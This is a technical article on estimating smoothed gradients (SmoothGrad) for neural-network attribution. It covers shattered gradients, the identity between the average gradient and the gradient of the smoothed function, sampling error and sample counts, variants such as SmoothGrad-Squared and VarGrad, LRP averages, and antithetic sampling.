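# Estimating smoothed gradients of neural networks with few samples

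## Input gradients, why they are noisy, and what smoothing computes

A smoothed gradient is the average of a neural network's input gradient over many slightly altered copies of one input. Researchers use it mainly in explainable AI, to find out which parts of an input (such as pixels of an image) a prediction depends on. The plain gradient gives this kind of information at a single point with far less computation, but in deep networks it can change so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that the resulting picture looks like random noise. Averaging removes much of this noise but requires a separate run through the network for each altered copy.

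### The gradient as an attribution

Suppose a small classifier for handwritten digits takes a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a vector $x$ of 784 numbers, and outputs ten scores, one per digit. If the network labels an image as a 3, write $f(x)$ for the score of that class. An attribution gives each input feature a score that measures how much the network's output depends on that feature. In this example, the attribution has 784 numbers, which one can draw as a heat map over the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise takes $f$ to be the score of one class before the final conversion into probabilities. It distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which studies the effect of an outside intervention on a feature and needs assumptions about how the data arose.

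The simplest attribution is the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the vector of partial derivatives of $f$. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score for 3 changes when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and the other 783 stay the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) call the resulting picture a sensitivity map in *SmoothGrad*. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributes to it. In a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, for example, the gradient is $w$ for every image, even though a pixel of value zero contributes nothing to the score. A feature can also matter a great deal but have a tiny derivative if the score has levelled off with respect to it.

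### Gates and jumps

The classifier alternates two kinds of step. A linear step multiplies by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. A ReLU step (for rectified linear unit) then keeps every positive number and replaces every negative one by zero. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, the whole network is

$$z_1=W_1x+b_1,\quad a_1=\max(0,z_1),\quad z_2=W_2a_1+b_2,\quad a_2=\max(0,z_2),\quad f(x)=v^\top a_2+c.$$

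The Jacobian of a function or layer is the matrix of derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. For a linear step it is simply the weight matrix. For a ReLU step it is a diagonal matrix $D$, since each unit's output depends only on that unit's own input, and the diagonal entries are the gates: 1 for an active unit, 0 for an inactive one. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

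$$\nabla f(x)^\top = v^\top D_2(x)\,W_2\,D_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

Only the gates vary with $x$. A forward pass through the network determines them, and a backward pass multiplies the factors from left to right, so one pass in each direction yields the derivatives for all 784 pixels. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, because a convolution is a weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries.

As long as $x$ moves without flipping a gate, the gradient stays constant and $f$ is linear. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions with one linear function on each, as *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes. At the border between two regions, a gate flips and the gradient jumps by the derivative of $f$ with respect to that unit's output, times the gradient of the unit's input. The score itself does not jump, because the unit's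 output approaches zero from either side of the border.

An example with two pixels and two hidden units makes the contrast visible. Let

$$f(x)=2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)-3\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1).$$

At the input $(0.6,\,0.3)$ only the first unit is active, the score is 0.60 and the gradient is $(2,-2)$. At $(0.7,\,0.35)$ both units are active. The score drops only slightly, to 0.55, but the gradient changes to $(-1,-5)$. A heat map would therefore show pixel 1 as raising the score at the first input and lowering it at the second.

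### Shattered gradients

Two units give one or two borders to cross, while a deep network has a vast number. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) analyses how the effect of these borders grows with depth in networks with random, untrained weights. The paper uses networks that map one number to one number, with 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computes the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of the active units. As the input increases, the sum picks up one random weight after another, so the derivative follows a random walk. It jumps, but neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives because their sums share most of their terms. With 24 layers, the plot resembled white noise, in which the derivative at one grid point barely helps predict the derivative at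 the next.

Multiplying out the matrix product shows why. The derivative with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active and zero otherwise. When the weights are independent with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths active for both. Suppose each layer has $N$ units, half of them active for any one input and a quarter active for both inputs. Across $L$ layers, $(N/2)^L$ paths are active for one input but only $(N/4)^L$ for both, and the correlation is the ratio, $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 at ten layers.

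Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay. They give every path a way around each layer that no gate can close, and the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, which takes about 24 layers to fall to 0.001. Practical residual networks slow the decay further with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance, and with a factor $\beta$ that shrinks what each layer adds to its skip connection. With both, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For a residual network of 100 layers, their model predicts a correlation of 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and of 0.1 when $\beta$ is 1.

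These formulas don't account for the distance between the two inputs. They assume that a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both, whereas two inputs close enough to activate exactly the same units have identical gradients at any depth. The evidence that gradients at nearby inputs decorrelate comes from the grid experiment, where the spacing was under 0.02. The assumed quarter matched the measured average in networks with batch normalisation, but without batch normalisation the share of units active for both inputs rose with depth. Convolutional networks fed with CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern, with gradients losing their structure much faster in networks without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training, but left open by how much.

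Smilkov and colleagues plotted a trained network's derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from a correctly classified photograph to a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. A person could not tell the two images apart and the classification never changed along the line, yet the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) connect the speckle in attribution maps with shattered gradients. This connection is plausible but inferred, since the theorem covers random weights and the plot follows a single pixel. Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision.

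### The average gradient is the gradient of the average

If the gradient at one point is an accident of which side of many borders the point lies on, a natural remedy is to average over a neighbourhood. Let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with an independent component for each pixel and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The smoothed function is the network's average output under this noise, and the smoothed gradient is its average input gradient:

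$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)],\qquad g_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The smoothed gradient is the ordinary gradient of the network's output blurred with a Gaussian, so $g_\sigma(x)=\nabla f_\sigma(x)$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves this identity for attribution.

A direct derivation starts from the difference quotient. Brighten pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$, and write $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere. The change in the smoothed function, divided by $h$, is

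$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\varepsilon+h e_i)-f(x+\varepsilon)}{h}\right].$$

As $h$ shrinks to zero, the fraction tends to the partial derivative of $f$ at $x+\varepsilon$ wherever that point lies inside a linear region. The fraction also stays within a fixed bound because a ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $K$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Kd$. When a bounded random quantity converges with probability one, its average converges to the average of its limit (the dominated convergence theorem), so the average of the fraction tends to the average partial derivative.

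The kinks of the ReLU units don't invalidate this argument. The borders between regions have zero volume, so Gaussian noise lands exactly on one with probability zero. The derivative that the software assigns to a ReLU at exactly zero therefore doesn't matter; PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). When a small step $h$ crosses a border, the fraction stays bounded because $f$ is continuous there.

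Wang and colleagues instead use Stein's lemma. They differentiate the Gaussian density rather than the network, which gives $\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$, and then show that this equals the average gradient. The formula contains no derivative of $f$. It also explains why the smoothed function has derivatives of every order, while the second derivative of the original network is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks.

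The identity depends on continuity. A step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above has a derivative of 0 everywhere except at a single point, so its average derivative is 0, although the smoothed step rises. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the ReLU and the step function to show that the identity can hold for functions with kinks but fails for functions that are not absolutely continuous, which roughly means functions that cannot be recovered by adding up their derivatives. Torop and colleagues quote a version of Stein's lemma that requires only a derivative almost everywhere and a finite average gradient. These conditions are too weak, since the step function meets both. This does not affect their own results, because ReLU networks are Lipschitz.

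This failure has practical consequences in robotics, where simulated contact between objects makes outcomes jump. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that averaged gradients are then wrong however many samples one takes. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) test for such jumps and switch to another estimator near them. For image classifiers, it is better to differentiate a class score or a probability than the predicted label, because the label is a step function of the input.

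### One ReLU unit

For a single unit $f(x)=\max(0,x)$ with one input, everything has a formula. The gradient is the gate, a hard step from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. Its average over the noise, the expected gate, is the probability that the unit is active:

$$g_\sigma(x)=P(x+\varepsilon>0)=\Phi(x/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed function is $f_\sigma(x)=x\,\Phi(x/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(x/\sigma)$, with $\varphi$ the normal density, and differentiating it gives $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ again, as the identity requires. With $\sigma=1$ the expected gate is 0.16 at $x=-1$, exactly one half at $x=0$, and 0.84 at $x=1$. The step has become a ramp whose steepest slope is about $0.4/\sigma$, so more noise makes a gentler ramp.

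A unit with input $w^\top x+b$ receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, and its expected gate is $\Phi\big((w^\top x+b)/(\sigma\lVert w\rVert)\big)$. In a network with one hidden layer it is enough to put expected gates in place of gates. In the two-pixel example, with $\sigma=0.1$, this gives:

| Input | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | (2, −2) | (1.25, −2.69) |
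| (0.7, 0.35) | (−1, −5) | (0.07, −3.90) |

The smoothed gradient still changes between the two inputs, but by less than half as much, and without a jump. The exact formula does not hold for deeper networks, because their gradients contain products of gates from different layers. The same noise affects all of these gates, so the average of their product is generally not the product of their averages.

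### Sampling error and bias

For a deep network, one therefore has to estimate $g_\sigma(x)$. Smilkov and colleagues' SmoothGrad draws $n$ noisy copies of the input and averages their gradients. People use the name SmoothGrad for both this finite-sample average and its expected value, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives them separate symbols.

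An estimate $\hat g$ can miss the smoothed gradient in two ways. Sampling error is the random error of an average over finitely many samples, and it shrinks as samples are added. Bias is the error that remains however many samples one draws. Together they make up the mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g-g_\sigma\rVert^2=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\text{variance}.$$

Plain sampling is unbiased. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2024) proves this in a more general setting. With $n$ samples, the variance is $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of a single noisy gradient, summed over all pixels. The typical error is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

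When samples are few, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For the single ReLU unit at $x=1$ with $\sigma=1$, the correct value is 0.84. The plain gradient is always 1, so using it as the estimate gives a bias of 0.16 and no sampling error. The average of $n$ sampled gates is unbiased, but its typical error is $0.37/\sqrt n$, which is below 0.16 only with six or more samples.

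A small spread among the samples also does not guarantee a small error. Two ReLU units can form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. This function is continuous, so the identity holds, and with $\sigma=1$ its smoothed gradient at the ramp is about 0.4. But a noisy copy lands on the ramp only about four times in 10,000. With 50 samples there is a 98 per cent chance that all of them miss it, and the estimate is then 0 with no visible spread. If one sample hits the ramp, the estimate is 20. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, meaning that the average is correct in the long run but misleading at any practical sample size. The example does not show how often trained classifiers contain ramps this steep.

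Each sample requires one forward and one backward pass. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, observe that this keeps sample counts low in practice, and they average the Jacobians layer by layer instead. All these methods try to approximate $g_\sigma(x)$ as closely as possible with a given number of network passes.

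## Sampling the average gradient: procedure, error and number of samples

SmoothGrad, the sampling procedure that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$. Smilkov and colleagues give the noise level as a percentage of the range between the smallest and the largest pixel value, so 10 per cent noise on pixel values from 0 to 255 means $\sigma=25.5$.
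2. Draw $n$ independent noise images $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ and add each one to the input $x$.
3. Run every noisy copy forward through the network, then backward from the score of the class in question. This class stays the same for all copies, even if the network would assign some of them to another class.
4. Average the $n$ gradients pixel by pixel:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

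*AdaptGrad* (2024) describes this as Monte Carlo integration, which uses an average over random points in place of an integral that is too hard to compute. The copies do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but the total computation grows in proportion to $n$. Each sample can also take a lot of computation. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) applies the same average to weather models that feed each forecast back in as the next input, so a single sample requires a forward and a backward pass through every forecast step.

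### The original experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs, and on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. To choose the noise level $\sigma$, they varied it on five photographs of gazelles, averaging 50 samples each time. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the photograph, although the ideal level varied by image. They then fixed the noise at 10 per cent and varied the number of samples $n$. The maps became smoother as $n$ grew, but changed little visibly beyond 50 samples.

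"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compares SmoothGrad with three other methods on 200 random images. SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient and than Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The paper tests images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, by subtracting the map for one class from the map for the other, and SmoothGrad separated the objects best. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

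*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) judged all of this by eye, because there was no correct map to compare with. How a map looks also depends on how it is drawn. For ImageNet, the paper showed the absolute value of each entry, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a bright ball on a dark background gives positive ones. It also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise turn the rest of the map almost black. The figure of 50 samples is therefore the point at which a map drawn this way stops changing visibly. That point varies between cases. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) shows a photograph of a matchstick for which the SmoothGrad map of a ResNet-50 classifier still became smoother from 50 to 200 and from 200 to 800 samples.

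### How the error falls

For a single pixel, let $\mu$ be the smoothed gradient and $s$ the standard deviation of the derivative across noisy copies. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of $n$ derivatives has variance $ns^2$ and their average has variance $s^2/n$. Relative to the value one wants to estimate, the typical error is

$$\frac{s}{|\mu|}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the derivative is 11 for half of the noisy copies and −9 for the other half. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 10, so the ratio $s/|\mu|$ is 10. With 50 samples, the typical error is $10/\sqrt{50}\approx1.4$ times the mean, and the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in four. Reducing the error to 10 per cent of the mean requires $\sqrt n=100$, or 10,000 samples. If a forward and a backward pass together take 10 milliseconds, 50 samples take half a second and 10,000 take 100 seconds.

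For a whole map, let $r$ be the typical length of the error vector divided by the length of the smoothed gradient. Cosine similarity measures how well two maps agree in direction: it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for maps that differ only in overall scale and near 0 for unrelated ones. Write the estimate as $\hat g=g_\sigma+e$. If the errors are independent across pixels, the positive and negative terms in the dot product of $g_\sigma$ and $e$ largely cancel in a big image. This gives

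$$g_\sigma\cdot\hat g\approx\lVert g_\sigma\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert\hat g\rVert^2\approx(1+r^2)\lVert g_\sigma\rVert^2,\qquad \cos(g_\sigma,\hat g)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

For a map whose standard deviation is 10 times its mean, the formula gives these values:

| Samples | Relative error | Cosine similarity with the true map | Cosine similarity of two separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
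| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The last column offers a practical check. Two estimates from separate sets of $n$ samples have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1+r^2)$, and the square root of this value is the similarity of each estimate to the unknown true map. The check needs no extra samples, because one can average the two estimates afterwards. It fails if all samples miss a rare but steep part of the function.

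Treating the errors as independent across pixels is a simplification, because many pixels feed into the same units and a flipped gate changes many derivatives at once. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate does not depend on this assumption, but when the errors are correlated, the terms in the dot product of $g_\sigma$ and $e$ cancel less reliably, so the similarity varies more from run to run.

The square root also explains why 50 samples can look like enough. Averaging 50 samples removes 86 per cent of the error of a single noisy gradient, so more samples can remove only the other 14 per cent. Whether that remainder matters depends on $s/|\mu|$. If this ratio is 1, the remaining error is 14 per cent of the signal, but if it is 10, for example, the error is still larger than the signal. The ratio varies with the network, the input and the noise level, and one can estimate it from the samples.

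Recent work still uses tens of samples. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used 20 samples with $\sigma=0.1$ to study which objects game-playing agents rely on. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) tested 25, 50 and 100 samples, and describes several hundred as too slow for practical use. If the ratio were 10, using 20 to 100 samples would give cosine similarities between 0.41 and 0.71.

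### The smoothed gradient as a linear fit

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which uses no gradients, converge to the same explanation if both use the same noise. C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous features. LIME alters the input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. C-LIME alters the input by adding Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares.

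The proof looks for the slope vector $w$ and the intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x+\varepsilon)-b-w^\top\varepsilon\big)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]=b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]w$. The noise has mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2I$, so the right-hand side is $\sigma^2w$ and $w=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. By Stein's lemma, this is the smoothed gradient, which is therefore the slope of the linear function that best matches the network's output under the noise. The theorem also covers noise that is correlated across features.

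With finitely many samples, the two methods differ greatly. C-LIME needs no backward pass, which helps when only the network's outputs are accessible. But its linear fit has $d$ slopes and an intercept, so it needs at least $d+1$ outputs to have a unique solution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,529 forward passes, whereas each backward pass in SmoothGrad yields all 150,528 derivatives.

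### Guarantees for finite samples

Agarwal and colleagues also bounded the number of samples. Let $G$ be an upper limit on the length of the gradient anywhere in the input space. Their result for SmoothGrad is that the error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge C\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac d\delta,$$

where $C$ is some fixed constant. For C-LIME, with network outputs between −1 and 1, the requirement is

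$$n\ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\ \lVert x\rVert,\ 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}.$$

Both bounds grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, which is consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The bound for C-LIME has an extra factor $d$, which is consistent with C-LIME having to fit $d$ slopes.

Neither bound can be used to calculate a sample count, because the paper does not give a value for $C$. The SmoothGrad bound also depends on $G$, the largest gradient anywhere, while the typical error depends on how much the gradient varies around one input. If $G$ is ten times the typical spread, the bound requires a hundred times as many samples as needed, ignoring the constant and the logarithm.

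The proof for SmoothGrad has a gap as well. It requires every entry of the map to be accurate to within $\epsilon/\sqrt d$ and then adds up the probabilities that an entry fails. If each entry is known only to be at most $G$, this argument requires $d$ times as many samples as the stated bound, or about 150,000 times for the colour image. A different argument closes the gap. The average length of the error is at most $G/\sqrt n$, and replacing a single sample changes this length by at most $2G/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a quantity strays far from its average, then implies that the error stays below $3.45\,G/\sqrt n$ with 95 per cent probability. About $12(G/\epsilon)^2$ samples are therefore enough, regardless of the number of pixels.

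The C-LIME bound grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, but in the paper's experiments both methods converged faster with less noise. The paper attributes this mismatch to its worst-case analysis. The bound's dependence on $\lVert x\rVert$ also comes from the proof, which fits a line through the origin. A fit with an intercept gives the same slopes wherever the origin is.

In these experiments, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 samples, far fewer than expected from the paper's bounds. But the networks had only ten units in each hidden layer, and the inputs had between 2 and 15 features, such as a company's profit and sales. The networks also used ELUs, which in their standard form have a continuous derivative, whereas the derivative of a ReLU jumps at zero. Even here, the methods converged more slowly for a network with 86 per cent accuracy than for one with 96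 per cent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many samples a deep ReLU classifier for photographs requires.

Another theorem in the paper says that moving the input by a distance $D$ changes the smoothed gradient by at most $GD/(2\sigma)$, but the constant $1/2$ is too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, which two ReLU units can represent, $G$ is 1 and the smoothed gradient with $\sigma=1$ is $2\Phi(x)-1$. Its slope at zero is 0.80, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.5. Replacing $1/2$ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ corrects the bound, and the main conclusion still holds that more noise makes the smoothed gradient more stable. The bound applies only to the exact average. Two estimates with fresh noise also differ by their sampling errors, even for identical inputs.

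### Absolute values, squares and variances

Several variants average something other than the signed derivative. Writing $\partial_i f$ for the derivative with respect to pixel $i$, they are

$$\text{absolute: } \mathbb{E}\,|\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)|,\qquad \text{squared: } \mathbb{E}\,[(\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon))^2],\qquad \text{variance: } \operatorname{Var}[\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

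The squared version is called SmoothGrad-Squared, or SquareGrad in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). The variance version is called VarGrad, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) credits to Adebayo and colleagues. In practice, an average over samples replaces each expectation.

These quantities can rank pixels very differently. Compare the pixel from the earlier example, whose derivative is 11 or −9, with a pixel whose derivative is always 5:

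| Version | Derivative 11 or −9 | Derivative always 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 5 |
| Absolute | 10 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 101 | 25 |
| VarGrad | 100 | 0 |

SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of the derivative's mean plus its variance, here $1+100$ and $25+0$. A high value can therefore mean either that the score consistently rises or falls with the pixel, or that the derivative fluctuates strongly around zero.

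VarGrad measures only how the gradient fluctuates under the noise. For a smooth function, the gradient at a nearby point is approximately $\nabla f(x)+H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the variance for pixel $i$ is roughly $\sigma^2\sum_jH_{ij}^2$, which does not depend on $\nabla f(x)$. This fits Seo and colleagues' result, reported in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, and the variance comes from flipped gates instead. The expected value of SmoothGrad is the gradient blurred with a Gaussian, so Seo and colleagues' other conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, cannot be literally true.

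The variants also differ in sampling error. For the pixel that alternates between 11 and −9, the absolute derivative is 11 or 9, with a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean. Fifty samples estimate that mean to within about 1.4 per cent, while the error of the signed average is 140 per cent. An absolute or squared map can therefore need far fewer samples than the smoothed gradient. This advantage disappears when large derivatives are rare. If a derivative is 100 for one noisy copy in a hundred and 0 for the rest, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean for the signed, absolute and squared derivatives alike.

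Taking absolute values before averaging gives a different result from taking them after. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients and then take absolute values for display, whereas Sarpong and Commey put the absolute value inside the average in their definition of SmoothGrad. Taking absolute values after averaging makes sampling error look like signal. With 50 samples and a standard deviation of 10 per sample, a pixel whose smoothed gradient is exactly 0 is displayed as 1.13 on average, and a pixel whose smoothed gradient is 1 is displayed as 1.40.

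Taking more samples lowers this floor, but averaging many finished maps does not. Beylier and colleagues, for example, sum the absolute values over the pixels of each object in a game and average the result over 50 inputs. In a modified version of Pong, SmoothGrad assigned more than 60 per cent of the total to the background. Sampling error may have inflated this share, since the background covers most of the screen. But it cannot fully explain the result, because a method that blurs parts of the image without random sampling also assigned more than 60 per cent to the background.

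Taking absolute values before averaging changes the quantity itself. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the average of an absolute value is generally different from the absolute value of an average, so the identity between the average gradient and the gradient of the smoothed function no longer holds. One might still hope that the result is the gradient of some other smoothed function. The two-pixel network $f(x)=2\max(0,x_1-x_2)-3\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ rules this out. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the expected gates of its two units. The noise in $x_1-x_2$ is independent of the noise in $x_1+x_2$, so the probability that both units are active is $p_1p_2$. The gradient is $(2,-2)$ if only the first unit is active, $(-3,-3)$ if only the second is, and $(-1,-5)$ if both are. Averaging the absolute values gives

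$$A_1=2p_1+3p_2-4p_1p_2,\qquad A_2=2p_1+3p_2.$$

If $A$ were the gradient of a function with continuous second derivatives, the rate at which $A_1$ changes with $x_2$ would equal the rate at which $A_2$ changes with $x_1$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. Raising $x_1$ increases both $p_1$ and $p_2$, at rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, while raising $x_2$ decreases $p_1$ at rate $q_1$ and increases $p_2$ at rate $q_2$. The difference between the two rates is

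$$\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial x_2}-\frac{\partial A_2}{\partial x_1}=-4\big[q_1(1-p_2)+p_1q_2\big].$$

Both terms in the brackets are positive at every input, so the rates never agree and $A$ is not the gradient of any such function. The exception is a network in which no derivative changes sign under the noise, and the absolute version then equals the smoothed gradient up to fixed signs.

### Averages of relevance maps

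One can also average attributions other than gradients over noisy copies. Binder and colleagues analysed how quickly such averages converge for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network, and each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs. An input's contribution $c_b$ to a unit is its value times its weight. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the unit's positive contributions and $S_-$ the sum of its negative ones. In the variant LRP-β, the unit passes the following share to input $b$:

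$$\frac{(1+\beta)\,c_b}{S_+}\ \text{ if } c_b>0,\qquad -\frac{\beta\,c_b}{S_-}\ \text{ if } c_b<0.$$

If a unit has contributions of both signs, the shares add up to $(1+\beta)-\beta=1$. Like the gradient, the complete attribution is a product of one matrix per layer, but the matrices contain these shares instead of derivatives.

Binder and colleagues then apply Hoeffding's inequality. If an entry of the map always lies in an interval of width $R$, its average is within $t$ of the expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

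$$n\ge\frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac2\delta.$$

The error thus falls as $1/\sqrt n$ for both relevance and gradients, and only $R$ differs. For gradients, the bound on $R$ is proportional to the product of the norms of all weight matrices. For LRP-β, the bound does not depend on the weights, because doubling all weights of a layer doubles both the numerator and the denominator of each share. $R$ is 1 if $\beta=0$, and $2^{L-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{L-1}$ for a network of $L$ layers if $\beta>0$.

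In practice, these bounds are very loose. With $\beta=1$ and ten layers, $R$ is about 790,000. With $\beta=0$, a tolerance of 0.01 at 95 per cent probability requires about 18,400 samples. Even this tolerance is about 1,500 times the average entry for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, because the total relevance of at most 1 is spread over all pixels. The bounds' independence from the weights is also less useful than it seems, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of the gradient, which leaves the relative error unchanged.

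The paper therefore also measured convergence directly, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. For each photograph, it computed two averages from separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between them. Before scaling, the distances were usually hundreds or thousands of times larger for gradients than for LRP. Scaling each average to length 1 removed most of this gap. On ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the gradient distances were then 2.2 to 3.1 times those of LRP-β with $\beta=0$, and 1.0 to 1.3 times those with $\beta=1$. On Swin-V2-Tiny, gradients converged faster than LRP-γ, a variant that amplifies positive contributions.

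The gradient maps in this comparison are averages of squared gradients, so they correspond to SmoothGrad-Squared. The comparison also included a signed attribution, the gradient times the input. On ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, its scaled distances were 5.4 to 8.0 times those of LRP-β with $\beta=0$, and about two and a half times those of the squared gradient. Cancellation between positive and negative derivatives would produce such a difference, but multiplying by the input may also contribute. LRP's averages converge faster, but they converge to the expected relevance map, not a smoothed gradient, so LRP does not reduce the computation needed to estimate a smoothed gradient.

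## Getting more accuracy from the same number of samples

Plain sampling draws every noise vector independently and averages the raw gradients. We can instead choose noise vectors that balance each other, or correct each gradient with a quantity whose average is known. Both methods can lower the variance while still giving an unbiased estimate of $g_\sigma(x)$. Since the variance of plain sampling is $V/n$, halving the variance has the same effect as doubling the number of samples.

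### Antithetic pairs

Antithetic sampling uses each noise vector twice, the second time with its sign reversed:

$$\hat g_{\text{anti}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n/2}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)+\nabla f(x-\varepsilon_k)\big].$$

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $-\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon$. Each gradient in the sum therefore has expected value $g_\sigma(x)$, so the estimate is unbiased.

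To see when pairs help, split the noisy gradient into an even part, which stays the same when the noise changes sign, and an odd part, which flips:

$$g_{\pm}(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\pm\nabla f(x-\varepsilon)\big].$$

The average of a pair is exactly $g_+(\varepsilon)$. Any term that is linear in the noise, such as $H\varepsilon$ for a fixed matrix $H$, is odd and cancels. The even part is identical in both copies, so for this part the second network pass yields nothing new. If $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the variances of the two parts, then $n$ gradients give

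$$\text{plain: }\frac{V_++V_-}{n},\qquad\text{antithetic: }\frac{2V_+}{n}.$$

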